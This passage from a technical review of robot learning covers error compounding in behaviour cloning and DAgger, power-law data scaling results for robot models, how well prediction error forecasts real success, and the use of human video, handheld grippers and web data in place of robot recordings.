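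Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this drift in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator's action at any step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator visited. Let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. For a cloned policy $\hat{\pi}$ and a demonstrator $\pi^{*}$, they proved that

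$$J(\hat{\pi})\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\epsilon$$

The square comes from adding up the damage that each possible first mistake could do. A mistake at the first step can spoil all $T$ steps, one at the second step can spoil $T-1$, and so on. The sum is

$$\epsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which roughly quadruples when the task becomes twice as long. Take an error rate of 0.1% per step. If the model always recovers immediately, it can expect 0.1 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 0.2 in a task of 200. If it never recovers, the numbers are about 5 and 19.

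Success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent completes each step with 95% reliability and any failure ruins the task, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps ($0.95^{20}$). To finish 95% of such tasks, it would need 99.7% reliability per step. But if it could recover from half of its failures, its effective reliability would be 97.5% per step and it would finish 60% of the tasks, even if it made mistakes just as often.

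The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and real systems often do better. Many tasks tolerate small errors. For example, a plate can go into a rack at several angles. Predicting several movements at once also reduces the number of decisions. A robot that makes 50 movements a second needs 1,000 for a 20-second task, but if it outputs them in blocks of 50, it makes only 20 decisions. However, it then reacts more slowly if something goes wrong in the middle of a block.

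One remedy is to collect data in the situations the model reaches when it acts. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The developer first trains a model on ordinary demonstrations, then lets it attempt the task and records the situations it reaches. An expert supplies the action they would have taken in each one. The developer adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the model and repeats the process.

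In one experiment, a program learned to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. More laps by the expert did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after fifteen rounds.

DAgger's guarantee replaces the $T^2\epsilon$ in the bound with a term proportional to $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over afterwards. If the robot grips a plate too low, $u$ is small and the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the robot drops the plate on a stone floor, even the expert can't recover, so $u$ may be as large as the number of steps remaining, which makes the growth quadratic again.

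This raises the cost of the data in a way that the hourly price doesn't reflect. A person can't easily look at a picture of a tilted plate and say what each joint should do, so robot developers often have an operator watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. The operator may wait through many minutes of competent work for a few seconds of useful correction, so $k$ is very low. The developer also can't collect all the corrections in advance, because they depend on the mistakes a particular model makes. Retraining changes those mistakes, so somebody has to watch the robot again.

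## How robot performance grows with more data

An hour of teleoperation costs about the same whether it is a company's first or its ten-thousandth, so the case for recording more depends on how much each extra hour improves the robot. Researchers describe that improvement with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. For data, the usual form is

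$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data, $L$ is the error on examples the model did not train on, $D_c$ is a scale constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls. Multiplying the data by $k$ divides the error by $k^{\alpha}$, so halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data. That is about 10 times as much if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and about 1,000 times as much if $\alpha$ is 0.1. A developer with 10,000 hours of data would need about 100,000 hours in the first case and about 10 million in the second.

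Many versions add a constant for the error that more data can't remove. If the gripper hides a screw from the camera, for example, more recordings from the same camera won't show it.

The error $L$ can be either prediction error or the failure rate. Prediction error is how much the model's movements differ from a demonstrator's on recordings kept out of training, and a computer can calculate it without a robot. The failure rate is the share of attempts in which the robot doesn't complete its task. Users care about failures, but many scaling laws describe prediction error because it is much easier to measure.

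### GEN-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1

In November 2025 Generalist reported that error fell as a power law with the amount of pretraining data for GEN-0, its model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data. The company pretrained models on subsets of different sizes, then post-trained them all on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. Models pretrained on more data predicted the demonstrators' movements better on all 16 sets. For one set, handling clothes, Generalist used the fitted curve to predict the error of a model pretrained on a billion trajectories.

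The company also compared models on real robots without telling the evaluators which model was which. After post-training on only 5.6 hours of task recordings, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Models trained on the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task recordings had the highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases.

Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while models with six and seven billion kept getting better. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, saw something similar on a much smaller scale when they trained a simulated robot to roll a ball to a target. Extra demonstrations had no predictable effect with a small network, but with a larger one the failure rate followed a power law almost exactly as demonstrations were added. A plateau can therefore mean that the model is too small to benefit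 from more data.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026) gives success rates for each amount of data. Xiaomi's team pretrained a five-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, and on an eighth, a quarter and half of that amount. The team had 100,000 hours but used only what fitted its computing budget. Prediction error on held-out recordings fell with each increase in data. With the two smallest amounts, the error fell and then rose during training, a sign that the model was memorising its examples.

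The team then post-trained each version in the same way and tested it on four tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The post-training data included these tasks, but not the rooms or objects used in the test. The version with no action pretraining succeeded 26% of the time. Pretraining on an eighth of the action data raised this to 53%, and using all of it raised it to 75%. The success rate for storing shoes rose from zero to 75%.

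The last doubling of data, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, cut the failure rate from 31% to 25%, or by about a fifth. Under a power law with $\alpha=0.3$, every doubling removes 19% of failures, and the improvement from 2,500 to 20,000 hours fits the same exponent. With a constant exponent, each doubling gains fewer percentage points because fewer failures are left to remove, so the last gain of only 6 points does not imply a plateau.

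If this curve continued, 100,000 hours would bring the failure rate to about 15%. Reaching 1% would take about 900 million hours, more than the 750 million hours needed to read a modern language model's training text. This extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be trusted, but it suggests that more pretraining alone is not a practical way to reach 99% reliability.

Robots improve much faster with recordings of the task itself. Xiaomi's team fine-tuned its model on four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading laundry, using 36 hours of recordings in total. The model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for $\pi_{0.5}$ after fine-tuning on the same data. In blind trials, the Toyota Research Institute found that a pretrained model needed only a third to a fifth as much task data as a model trained on one task from scratch, according to *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI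 Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on AI for robots and other physical systems. Without fine-tuning, Toyota's pretrained model had mixed results. So far, large pretraining datasets seem most useful for reducing the task data needed to teach each new task.

In Xiaomi's experiments, model size affected prediction error less than data did, but it clearly affected success. Versions with about two, five and ten billion parameters succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time. Yu and colleagues tested a 552-billion-parameter model, which generally helped most when demonstrations were scarcest. With five demonstrations per task, its success rate on one set of simulated tasks was 77.4%, compared with 39.4% for a two-billion-parameter model.

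### Other estimates of the exponent

An exponent of 0.3 is close to the average from older and smaller experiments. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that reported success rates with different amounts of data, and fitted a separate power law to each. Across 131 fits, the mean exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217. At the median, halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data. The mean was 0.389 for tasks like those in training, which implies about 6 times as much data, and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, which implies nearly 90 times as much. If this difference is real, perfecting a robot on known tasks will take far less data than making it dependable on new ones.

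These estimates are rough. The formula had three adjustable numbers (a scale, an exponent and a floor), and some experiments had only three data points, so a curve could fit them perfectly even if the power law was wrong. In the typical experiment, the largest dataset was ten times the smallest, so the factor of 24 is an extrapolation. Sartor and Thompson also kept only the 87% of experiments with exponents between 0 and 1, which left out any in which more data failed to help.

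They concluded that robots improve faster with data than language models do, but the exponents alone don't show which field gets more from its data. An early estimate of the exponent for language was 0.076, which means halving the error would take about 9,000 times as much text. That exponent is for errors in predicting words, while theirs is for failed tasks, and a language model can become much more useful even when its prediction error falls only slightly.

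Newer experiments cover wider ranges of data size. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rose steadily as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, on 25 tasks and three types of robot. In *UniWAM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased their robot data from 250 to 5,000 hours. Success rose from 35% to 67% on simulated two-armed tasks with backgrounds and clutter that were not in the demonstrations. Twenty times the data roughly halved the failure rate, which gives an exponent of about 0.23.

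For prediction error, the UniWAM team fitted a different formula, in which $D$ counts hours of robot recordings and human video together:

$$L(D)\approx 0.03205-0.00302\,\ln D$$

The fit is very close ($R^2\approx0.98$), but the formula predicts zero error at about 40,600 hours, only four times the largest dataset the team used, and negative error beyond that, so it must break down before that point. Even a curve that matches every measured point can be badly wrong at ten times the scale, and the exponent may change. For a world model, *RoboJEPA* (2026) predicted the error of larger models two to three times more accurately by letting the exponent vary with scale.

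### Variety and repetition

These curves count every hour of data as equally useful. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations separately from the number of places and objects. They recorded demonstrations with handheld grippers and trained each model on a single task. Success in new places with new objects followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects seen in training. Beyond a threshold, extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping.

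The exponents for places and objects ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the error takes between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many places or objects. Four people used this finding to collect enough data in one afternoon to train models that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar places. A developer who can make a thousand more recordings should therefore probably make ten in each of a hundred kitchens rather than all thousand in one.

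*Physical AI* describes an experiment in which variety in camera positions and object arrangement mattered most. Choosing demonstrations from DROID on that basis improved real-world performance by up to 70%. In another experiment, on simulated tasks, researchers estimated how much each demonstration helped or harmed the finished model. Training on the most helpful third or less matched the leading results. A scaling curve based on unfiltered data can therefore understate the value of data, because some of the added demonstrations are redundant or harmful.

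Developers who run out of new recordings can train on the old ones again, but each repetition is worth less. The robot maker Astribot (2025), in *Mind to Hand*, tested a formula for this that other researchers had developed for language models. It replaces $D$ in the scaling law with an effective amount of data, $D'$:

$$D'=U+U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the amount of unique data, $R$ is the number of passes over it after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Suppose $R^{*}$ is 4 and a developer has 1,000 hours of data. Repeating them four times after the first pass makes them worth about 3,500 hours of new data, compared with 5,000 if repeated data were as useful as new data. No amount of repetition can make them worth more than 5,000.

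The formula's predictions closely matched the prediction errors that Astribot measured on pick-and-place recordings. Models trained on the original images did badly when the team changed the lighting and viewpoint of the test images. Adding such changes to the training images helped, so software can easily supply some variety, but it can't add a kitchen or a type of cupboard that nobody recorded.

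Counting training passes understates how much of a problem repetition is for robots. *Physical AI* points out that robot trajectories are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data even on the first pass.

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, propose counting only the experience that a robot can still find and use in a new situation. They suggest that errors on future tasks will fall as a power law in this usable experience, but they have yet to test this. Their system leaves the model's parameters unchanged and turns a few demonstrations into stored skills, which GPT-6 Astra selects and combines. The system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks, which shows that a robot can learn some tasks without the retraining that other scaling laws assume.

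### Precision

A robot that drops a ball into a basket can be off by several centimetres, whereas one that fits a connector may have less than a millimetre of leeway. Xu and colleagues measured how the precision a task requires affects the amount of data needed. They trained simulated robots to put a square peg into a square hole, with clearances ranging from 10 to 4 millimetres. At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent fell from 0.72 at the loosest fit to 0.19 at the tightest. Halving the failure rate therefore took 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and 38 times as many at 4.

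They then estimated the number of demonstrations, $N$, needed for a fixed success rate at a given clearance $P$:

$$\log N=\frac{m}{P-c}+n$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ depend on the task and the success rate. The constant $c$ is the smallest clearance the system can handle, however much data it has. As $P$ approaches $c$, the first term grows without limit, and $N$ grows faster than exponentially.

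If the logarithms are base 2, the only common base that keeps the fitted failure rates below 100% at the smaller dataset sizes, 90% success takes about 3,000 demonstrations at 10 millimetres and about 25 million at 4 millimetres. The second figure is a huge extrapolation from experiments with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, so its exact size is unreliable. But if teleoperators recorded 76 demonstrations an hour, as in the comparison with filmed demonstrations, 25 million would take more than 300,000 hours.

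Fortunately, $c$ depends on the equipment and the demonstrations as well as the task. In the main experiment it was 2.35 millimetres. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85, and changing the demonstrator lowered it to 1.27. The original demonstrator was a program that realigned the peg twice at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. Its replacement inserted the peg in one go and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successful demonstrations. These were easier to learn from because similar images no longer required different movements.

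A manufacturer with a precision problem should therefore try a better camera and cleaner demonstrations before paying for a hundred times as much data. Xu and colleagues have not tested the law on real robots, where worn parts and inaccurate joints might add other limits. They trained models only by imitation, and a robot that can feel its way into the hole or practise by trial and error may need far fewer demonstrations.

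The published exponents differ so much that a single figure for "robotics" would be misleading. Each multiple below is the increase needed to halve the error or failure rate.

| What increases | Test | Exponent | Increase needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining hours | Four real tasks in new rooms | About 0.30* | 10 times | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| Robot hours | Simulated tasks with altered scenes | About 0.23* | 20 times | *UniWAM* |
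| Demonstrations | Familiar tasks, mean of 15 fits | 0.389 | 6 times | Sartor and Thompson |
| Demonstrations | Unfamiliar tasks, mean of 27 fits | 0.155 | Nearly 90 times | Sartor and Thompson |
| Places or objects | One task, new places and objects | 0.446–0.844 | 2.3–4.7 times | Lin and colleagues |
| Demonstrations | Simulated peg, 10 mm clearance | 0.72 | 2.6 times | Xu and colleagues |
| Demonstrations | Simulated peg, 4 mm clearance | 0.19 | 38 times | Xu and colleagues |

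*\*Calculated from the published success rates, assuming that enough data would eliminate all failures.*

### How well prediction error forecasts success

If prediction error tracked success reliably, a developer could plan a data collection from a few cheap training runs. Some evidence suggests that it does. Generalist found that more pretraining lowered prediction error and increased success in its blind trials. *UniWAM* also reports that the two improved together and proposes prediction error as an indicator of a robot's ability, but the success rates it plots against data came from a simulator.

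Even when prediction error and task success improve together, they need not follow the same curve. An agent with 95% reliability per step completes the earlier 20-step task 36% of the time. If the chance of failing a step falls in proportion to prediction error, halving the error raises success to 60%, and halving it again raises success to 78%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, each halving takes ten times the data, but the first adds 24 points and the second only 18. For a 200-step task, the same two halvings would raise success from almost zero to 0.6% and then to 8%. A robot could therefore improve steadily for a long time before anyone saw it complete the task.

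*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether a model's prediction error forecasts its success on a real robot. Cowling trained four kinds of model on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm putting a ball in a basket, then compared the prediction errors of 82 trained models with their results in 930 trials on the real arm. For each kind of model, lower error went with higher success, but only because both improved with more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations forecast success just as well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, prediction error didn't show which would do better.

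Prediction error was a misleading way to compare different kinds of model. With 200 demonstrations, the kinds with lower errors tended to succeed less often, and the kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. Part of the reason is that Cowling measured some models' errors over longer sequences of movements, which makes the errors larger. But Cowling measured SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ over sequences of the same length. Their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%.

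Nearly all of that difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. When the arm did move, the two models succeeded 71% and 73% of the time. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the demonstrator always starts eventually. The model with the lowest prediction error failed in the same way in 96% of its trials. Its training recordings included the pause before the operator began to move, so it had plausibly learned to stay still whenever the arm was at rest. Cutting out the pauses raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, although the prediction errors had not indicated such an improvement.

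This was one simple task on one arm, but other researchers have had similar trouble. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compares 67 measures that can be computed without a robot with the results of real trials on delicate hand tasks. A model's best prediction loss in training had almost no correlation ($r=0.08$) with its success at inserting an object it had picked up. Xu and colleagues measured success directly because prediction error didn't reliably track it even in simulation.

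Prediction error is more useful for narrower questions. Once SmolVLA's arm was moving, lower error was a good guide to success, with a rank correlation of $-0.81$, where $-1$ would mean a perfect match. Developers can also use prediction error to check whether a model is still learning from new recordings, but they still need robot trials to choose which model to deploy. When Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed, the four versions' prediction errors differed by about 1%, but in ten trials each, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times.

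## Human movement and web images as substitutes for robot recordings

Robot recordings are expensive, so developers look for cheaper data that teaches part of the same skill. People can move a gripper by hand or wear a camera while they cook, and the web already holds billions of captioned pictures. Data that less closely resembles robot recordings tends to be more plentiful, but it contains less information about how a robot should move its joints.

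### Handheld grippers and wearable pincers

A handheld gripper such as UMI has the same kind of jaws as many robots, but a person holds it instead of a robot arm. As the person picks up a cup, the device records camera images, its own position and orientation (together called its pose), and how far the jaws are open. Suppose its pose is $W_0$ when the model has to choose a movement and $W_t$ a fraction of a second later, with both written as matrices. The action label is then the jaw opening together with

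$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1}W_t$$

When a person demonstrates a task with a handheld gripper, each movement can be recorded relative to the gripper's current pose, such as "four centimetres forward and ten degrees to the left", so it doesn't depend on where in the kitchen the person stood. A robot with a matching gripper can aim for the same relative pose, and its controller works out the joint angles.

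Such recordings supply accurate labels for the gripper but none for the arm. A person can bend an elbow around a tap in a way that a robot may not be able to copy. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues argue in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the device also makes it hard for people to work naturally.

The best evidence that these recordings can replace most robot data comes from GEN-1, which Generalist pretrained without any robot data. The model had to learn each task and the robot's body together from about one hour of robot recordings. Generalist published these success rates in April 2026:

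| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns show most clearly what the wearable recordings contributed, because they compare versions of GEN-0 with and without pretraining. The further rise to 99% came from GEN-1's additional data and computing, as well as reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. Another developer with the same recordings and one hour of robot data might therefore do much worse. Generalist chose the three tasks, and it acknowledges that some others it tried did not reach 99%.

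The wearable recordings may be better than teleoperation for training robots to work quickly. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0 and $\pi_0$. Generalist attributes this partly to its recordings, in which people move at a normal pace. Teleoperators are slower partly because they often can't see the object well and have to wait for the robot to respond.

### First-person video with tracked hands

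A head camera leaves the hands free, but the developer has to work out what the hands did. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) first uses software to estimate the camera's movement through the room and the positions of 21 points on each hand in every frame. Combining these estimates gives the wrist's pose in the room, so a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hand. The formula above then converts the wrist poses into labels for a robot arm.

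The fingers need another step, called retargeting, which converts a human hand position into one a robot hand can adopt. An optimisation program searches for the joint angles that best reproduce the tracked points without bending any robot joint past its limit. Zheng and colleagues did this for a hand with 22 movable joints. For a two-jaw gripper, *Open-HumanWAM* uses the distance between thumb and index finger. If that distance is 1 centimetre when the hand is closed and 9 when it is open, a distance of 5 centimetres sets the gripper half open.

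With 20,854 hours of such video, Zheng and colleagues trained a VLA on subsets of different sizes and measured how well it predicted hand movements in other human videos. They fitted the formula

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

which matched their five measurements almost perfectly ($R^2=0.998$). They describe $D$ as hours, but that would make the error negative beyond about 3,000 hours. $D$ is probably in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, like the UniWAM team's formula, it eventually predicts zero error, in this case at about three million hours.

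The average score on five real-robot tasks also rose, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. Both scores were measured after post-training on teleoperated demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and include credit for partly completed attempts. The tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

Zheng and colleagues then added a small training stage between the human video and the task demonstrations. They recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a teleoperated robot across 344 tabletop tasks, using the same camera positions and motion-tracking gloves. After this stage, the model could learn a new task from a single robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones. It scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles, for which it had one robot demonstration per bottle. Models that skipped either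 the large video collection or the matched stage failed. The matched recordings contained similar movements, including folding, so the result doesn't show that one demonstration can teach an entirely unfamiliar movement.

When the team left out the finger labels and trained on wrist movements alone, the robot did poorly on every task. It often held the tongs too weakly or closed its hand too early. Labels fitted to one robot hand still helped with another. Pretraining on human video raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks the team tried with a three-fingered robot.

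### Comparisons with robot pretraining

These results show that pretraining on human video is better than no pretraining, but a developer with a fixed budget also needs to know how human video compares with robot data. In June 2026 Ma and colleagues pretrained a world-action model, which predicts both future video and the movements to make, on 5,000 hours of either first-person video or robot recordings. They post-trained each version on 1,500 robot trajectories covering 15 tasks. In November many of the same researchers published *Open-HumanWAM*, which repeats the comparison using success rates in a simulator.

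| Test after 5,000 hours of pretraining | Human video | Robot recordings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, tasks in post-training | 0.0067 | 0.0071 | Ma and colleagues |
| Prediction error, new tasks | 0.0204 | 0.0254 | Ma and colleagues |
| Simulated success, new backgrounds | 52.3% | 45.6% | *Open-HumanWAM* |
| Simulated success, new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights | 27.6% | 22.4% | *Open-HumanWAM* |

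Human video's advantage in prediction error was largest on new tasks, where extra robot data brought no consistent improvement. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of human video. They also note that 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 trajectories, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. The advantage might shrink if the two datasets had equal numbers of trajectories, although a buyer who pays by the hour would still benefit from the extra ones in human video. The design may also have favoured human video, because the team kept the test tasks out of the robot pretraining data, whereas a broad collection of everyday video probably includes some similar tasks.

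The simulator results are more convincing than the prediction errors, because prediction error can rank models poorly. At 100 hours, robot data had a small advantage in the altered scenes. From 500 hours up, human video was better in every setting, and 1,000 hours of it did better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings.

Neither project compared the two kinds of pretraining on a physical robot. In the physical trials by Ma and colleagues, success with unfamiliar objects rose from zero to 90%, but the baseline was a model with no pretraining on movement. The physical trials in *Open-HumanWAM* used the same kind of baseline. When the tablecloth or lighting changed, the model without human video succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts, while the model pretrained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded in 27. Both versions had 50 robot demonstrations per task.

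Larger collections of human video have continued to help. In *Open-HumanWAM*, increasing the video from 100 to 50,000 hours raised the success rate in simulated scenes with new backgrounds from 49.1% to 73.2%, about nine points for each tenfold increase. Human video also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed later. A model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task did better in scenes with new backgrounds than one trained on fifty demonstrations and no human video.

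In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, pretrained on over a million hours of first-person video. The newsletter topicqueue gives the company's average scores on 14 tasks after robot post-training in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. The average was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. That rise was fairly steady, but the score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. A company that had stopped at 100,000 hours could easily have concluded that human video doesn't teach this skill.

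Developers who train robots on human video need good labels as well as a lot of footage. *Open-HumanWAM* reports a 13.0% success rate with new backgrounds after training on 1,000 hours of video without hand-motion labels. Labeling about half of the video raised the rate to 34.8%. In another test, the researchers combined four datasets that used different coordinate systems for hand movements. Converting them to a common system raised the success rate from 43.2% to 52.2%.

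A head camera also doesn't capture the close-up view from a robot's wrist. In one model design, adding wrist cameras during robot post-training reduced the success rate with new backgrounds from 46% to about 33%, apparently because the model had learned from a single view. The loss was much smaller with another design, and extra training on human video with wrist cameras recovered most of it.

Some of the human video in earlier research was unusually easy to learn from. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) say in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* that most such datasets contain staged movements that resemble a robot's, with hand positions measured by specialised equipment. *EgoScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* are more encouraging because most of their video shows ordinary activities.

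### Latent actions

Most video on the web has no hand tracking, and software can't always recover it, for instance when a sleeve or a saucepan hides the fingers. Latent actions are a way to learn from such video anyway. A latent action is a short code, inferred from two successive frames, that stands in for the missing action label. The usual method trains two networks together:

$$z_t=f(o_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat{o}_{t+1}=g(o_t,z_t)$$

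The first network, $f$, is an inverse dynamics model that outputs the code $z_t$ instead of a real action. The second network, $g$, predicts the later frame from only the earlier frame and the code. Training makes the prediction $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ as close as possible to the real frame $o_{t+1}$. The code has to be short, or $f$ could copy the whole later frame into it. If the only change is a hand moving left, a short code has to describe that movement.

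The developer then trains a vision-language model to predict these codes from an image and an instruction. The codes are not robot commands, so the last stage still needs recordings with real action labels.

*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 versions of this method. A simple early version did about as well as later, more elaborate ones, and codes of 32 numbers worked best overall. On four real tasks, a model that had first learned latent actions succeeded in 317 of 400 trials, compared with 259 for a model that had not. It also learned faster, reaching 85% after 10,000 steps of robot training, while the other model reached only 76% after 40,000.

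The videos in this experiment came mainly from robot datasets with the action labels left out. This is easier than learning from videos of people, because the arms already look and move like robot arms. Bu and colleagues plan to try YouTube videos next. They also found that quick measures of a code's quality could rule out bad versions but couldn't reliably identify the best one, so developers still have to test on robot tasks.

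Results with human video are weaker. For *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute inferred latent actions from 2,271 hours of human video together with robot video. Pretraining on these latent actions helped when the team had few robot demonstrations, but the benefit shrank as they added more and disappeared with plenty of robot data and computing.

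One likely reason is that a code describes whatever changes between frames, including changes a robot can't use. When someone wearing a camera turns their head, every object in the picture moves. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with copying human movements directly. The model learns about objects, scenes and tasks, which a robot can use, but also about the shape of the human body and the motion of the head.

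### Web images and text

Web images show far more kinds of objects than any robot dataset, but they contain no movements for a robot to copy. A VLA can lose some of the knowledge it inherited from such images if developers then train it only on robot recordings. In co-training, developers try to prevent this by continuing to train the model on images and text alongside robot data. Training then reduces a weighted sum of two errors, the error in predicted movements on robot examples and the error in predicted words on image-and-text examples.

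Lin, Arora and colleagues tested the effect of training robot models on image-and-text data alongside robot recordings. Their study, published at the robotics conference RSS in 2026, compared 89 models in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. The main robot dataset had 523 hours of recordings, and the image-and-text data mostly taught the models to locate objects and judge spatial relations. Adding the image-and-text data helped the robot cope with changed lighting and textures, perform tasks it had not seen, and follow instructions, especially about unfamiliar objects. It made no significant difference to performance on tasks already in the robot data.

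As in the RT-2 experiments, web data seem to help a robot decide what to do more than how to move. For example, a robot can learn from them that "the handle with soft bristles" is a brush. The unseen tasks in the simulator used familiar objects and surroundings, so a model could often succeed by combining skills it already had.

The Toyota team also found human video useful in this role. Latent actions from the video helped little, but written descriptions of it helped with unseen tasks and instructions. The team didn't try retargeted hand movements, so their results don't conflict with *EgoScale*.

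Combining all the useful sources gave the best results. The combined model succeeded in 72.6% of trials on unseen simulated tasks. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations for each of three long tasks, such as packing a bag, it completed 90.2% of the work on average. A model pretrained only on the main robot dataset was less precise and often failed to get a cap onto a bottle. But the combined model had also trained on 1,150 hours of data from other robots, so web images may have contributed little to the extra precision.

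### Force, touch and different bodies

A video of someone opening a jar shows the hand turning but not how hard it squeezes. Labels made from finger positions also leave out force. If a person grips a rigid cup 7 centimetres wide, the recorded opening is 7 centimetres whether they hold it lightly or firmly. A robot that closes its jaws to 7 centimetres may touch the cup without gripping it. Soft gripper fingers help because they bend under pressure, so a firmer grip is recorded as a smaller opening. Touch sensors could record force directly, but not for video that has already been filmed.

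Kareer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving gripper commands out of their human data. They thought it was too difficult to tell from video how far open a hand was while holding something, so their model learned only from robot recordings when to open and close the gripper.

Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that two robots given the same command to move a gripper can still behave differently when they touch something. A hand with three fingers may need to hold a cup in a different place from a hand with two. For handheld grippers, Domae and colleagues see the main remaining work as turning the recorded motion into stable contact on the robot that will do the job. An engineer can correct a difference in camera position or coordinates once, but slipping, friction and flexible joints usually require trials on the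 actual robot.

### How much robot data is still needed

Kareer and colleagues make the strongest case for collecting a lot of robot data. They took versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ with different amounts of robot pretraining and fine-tuned them on robot recordings and a few hours of human video. The human video showed something the robot recordings didn't, such as a new kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs by colour. The video helped only when the robot pretraining had covered enough tasks, places and robot bodies. With the full pretraining, adding the video raised success at tidying a spice rack in the new kitchen from 32% to 71%, and egg-sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%.

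The researchers also found that, with little robot pretraining, the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings were separate. As the pretraining became more varied, the two began to overlap, which may be why the model could learn from the human recordings. If so, a model has to train on data from many robots before it can use recordings of people as if they came from another robot.

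GEN-1 and *EgoScale* show that the reverse order also works, with a huge amount of human data first and a little robot data afterwards. Kareer and colleagues used only three to five hours of human video per task, too little to teach a model about movement in general, so their experiment couldn't show what 20,000 or 500,000 hours would do. Together, these results suggest that a model needs to train on a broad range of movements, and that people can provide most of them.

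Doing without robot data altogether is much harder. *Open-HumanWAM* tests a model on 20 real tasks without giving it any demonstrations of them. After pretraining on 14,600 hours of robot data, the model succeeded 20.0% of the time. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%, which is useful but still low. Dyna Robotics claims "zero-shot production-level performance" for DYNA-2, meaning that it works well enough for commercial use without task-specific training. This can hardly be true of most tasks, since the model averaged 53% on the company's 14 tasks even after robot post-training. The company's other claim, that a few hours of local fine-tuning are enough to master a new task, is closer to what Generalist reports.

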